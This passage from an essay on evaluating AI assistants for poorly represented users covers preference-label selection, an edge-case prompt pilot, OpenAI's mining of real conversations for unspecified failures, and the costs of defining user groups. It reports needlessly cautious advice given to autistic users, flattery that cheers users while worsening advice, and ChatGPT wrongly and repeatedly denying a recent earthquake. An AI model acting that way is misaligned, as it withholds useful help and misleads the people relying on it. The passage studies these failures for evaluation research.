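Random questions removed about a fifth of the average error, as expected from collecting a fifth of the labels, while the method removed nearly half. Doubling the priority of a target group and lowering ρ to −5 raised that group's score from 90.4% to 94.4%, but the worst-represented tenth lost 0.4 points. Giving priority to a chosen group therefore doesn't necessarily help the people the data represent worst.

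The gains shrank once the researchers trained a model on the labels. Compared with the best competing method of choosing questions, the average score rose by 0.3–0.5 points and the score for the worst-served tenth rose by 0.7–1.3. In a separate test on two collections, changing which users to prioritise moved each score by at most 0.13 points for people included in training. Choosing informative questions affected the finished model more than choosing whom to prioritise.

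The experiment also used synthetic preferences, and its target group was a random tenth of the personas rather than a real minority. Thirteen people ranked written answers and preferred those from the new method to those from random questions, but they were judging what would suit the personas, not themselves.

Testing with real unusual users could expose a weakness in how the method estimates e. The method has several other language models predict the same choice and assumes that their average is about right. If every model shares a stereotype, the people it misdescribes would wrongly appear well represented. Suppose all the models are 90% sure that an autistic user would prefer cautious advice. The estimated error is 0.09, so the question seems hardly worth asking. If the user wants the opposite, the true error is 0.81.

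### Failures nobody thought to test for

Testing by group can also miss failures that depend on the request. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that average scores hide three kinds of difficult case: those where goals conflict, where people with a legitimate interest disagree, and where essential information is missing. They want tests to check whether the assistant noticed the difficulty and handled it properly, for example by asking a question.

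Their evidence is much narrower than their argument. They wrote or generated 91 prompts designed to contain hidden difficulties and gave them to four models. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses handled the difficulty well, and another 13.5% handled it partly. In one failure, a form asked for a film's first exhibition date, and the model chose one of several plausible dates without asking which event counted.

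The prompts were meant to concentrate such failures, so the 13.7% figure doesn't measure how often they occur in ordinary use. Bao and colleagues judged the responses only by their own rubric, so they didn't measure how many failures a conventional test would have passed. The rubric also gives credit for clarifying questions, which some users would find tiresome. The prompts represent kinds of request, not groups of users, so the pilot can't show that any group gets worse service.

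OpenAI has searched real conversations for failures that nobody had specified. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's reasoning models searched for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, assessed whether ChatGPT had caused this, and grouped the failures by theme. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec.

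Some of these failures would be hard to plan for. One user had felt a strong earthquake and asked where it was centred. ChatGPT described a different earthquake, then repeatedly told the user there was no evidence of a recent one in their area. Another user lost data after ChatGPT misread an ambiguous request and wrote spreadsheet code that deleted entire rows.

The search is better suited to discovering kinds of failure than to counting failures. If mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation compared with 1% of the rest, more than 90% of violations occur in conversations where mood doesn't worsen.

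It could also miss some users' distress more than others'. The woman with the blood-pressure tablets writes bluntly from the start, so her messages may not change after a useless answer. Someone who is already desperate has less room to sound worse. Someone whom a classifier blocks at the first message may leave. Models may also misread mood in dialect, since their sentiment labels for tweets often changed when only the dialect did. Sheahan reports that the judging models worked across several languages, but gives no figures on how well they recognised distress in different groups.

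Users may show no distress when they don't know that an answer failed them, as when an autistic user gets needlessly cautious advice. According to Sheahan, the models found some failures that users apparently hadn't noticed, but only in conversations already flagged for another reason. Flattery can also improve a user's mood while making the advice worse.

OpenAI also searched only conversations from users whose settings let it use their data to improve its models, so the search may underrepresent people with reasons to guard their privacy.

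### Naming groups, and what it costs them

A developer can't calculate a group's score until someone defines the group. This is difficult even in medicine, which has detailed classifications. *MIMIC-RD* (2026), a diagnosis test with 145 patients, matched doctors' notes directly to a database of rare diseases because many of these diseases have no equivalent standard diagnosis code. Jiang and colleagues found a documented prevalence for only 372 of the 780 diseases in their records.

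A test's definitions also exclude some users. Burkert and colleagues chose languages with a settled written standard so that experts could agree on what was grammatical. That is sensible for a grammar test, but it excluded Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two writing systems. A test like this also misses speakers of non-standard dialects, even when it includes their language.

Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations, and testing 246 people from each would take about 252,000 people. A developer can test only some combinations, and could start with those that complaints or theory suggest are at risk. It would then need a fresh sample to confirm any bad result, because among hundreds of small groups, some will score badly by chance.

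Recording traits such as disability or race puts the people the test is meant to help at risk. A company that stores this information with users' accounts could leak it, use it for another purpose or have to hand it over to a court. Removing names gives limited protection to people with rare combinations of traits. Jiang and colleagues note that an unusual combination of medical findings can identify a patient, even in records already published.

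Developers can avoid some of this by paying volunteers to take part in separate tests, without linking the results to their ordinary accounts. Volunteers may differ from people who would never disclose a disability, but their answers would still be better evidence than a model's guess. Developers should ask them what they need from an answer as well as which groups they belong to. The woman with the tablets may have no diagnosis to report, but she can say that she loses track in long paragraphs.
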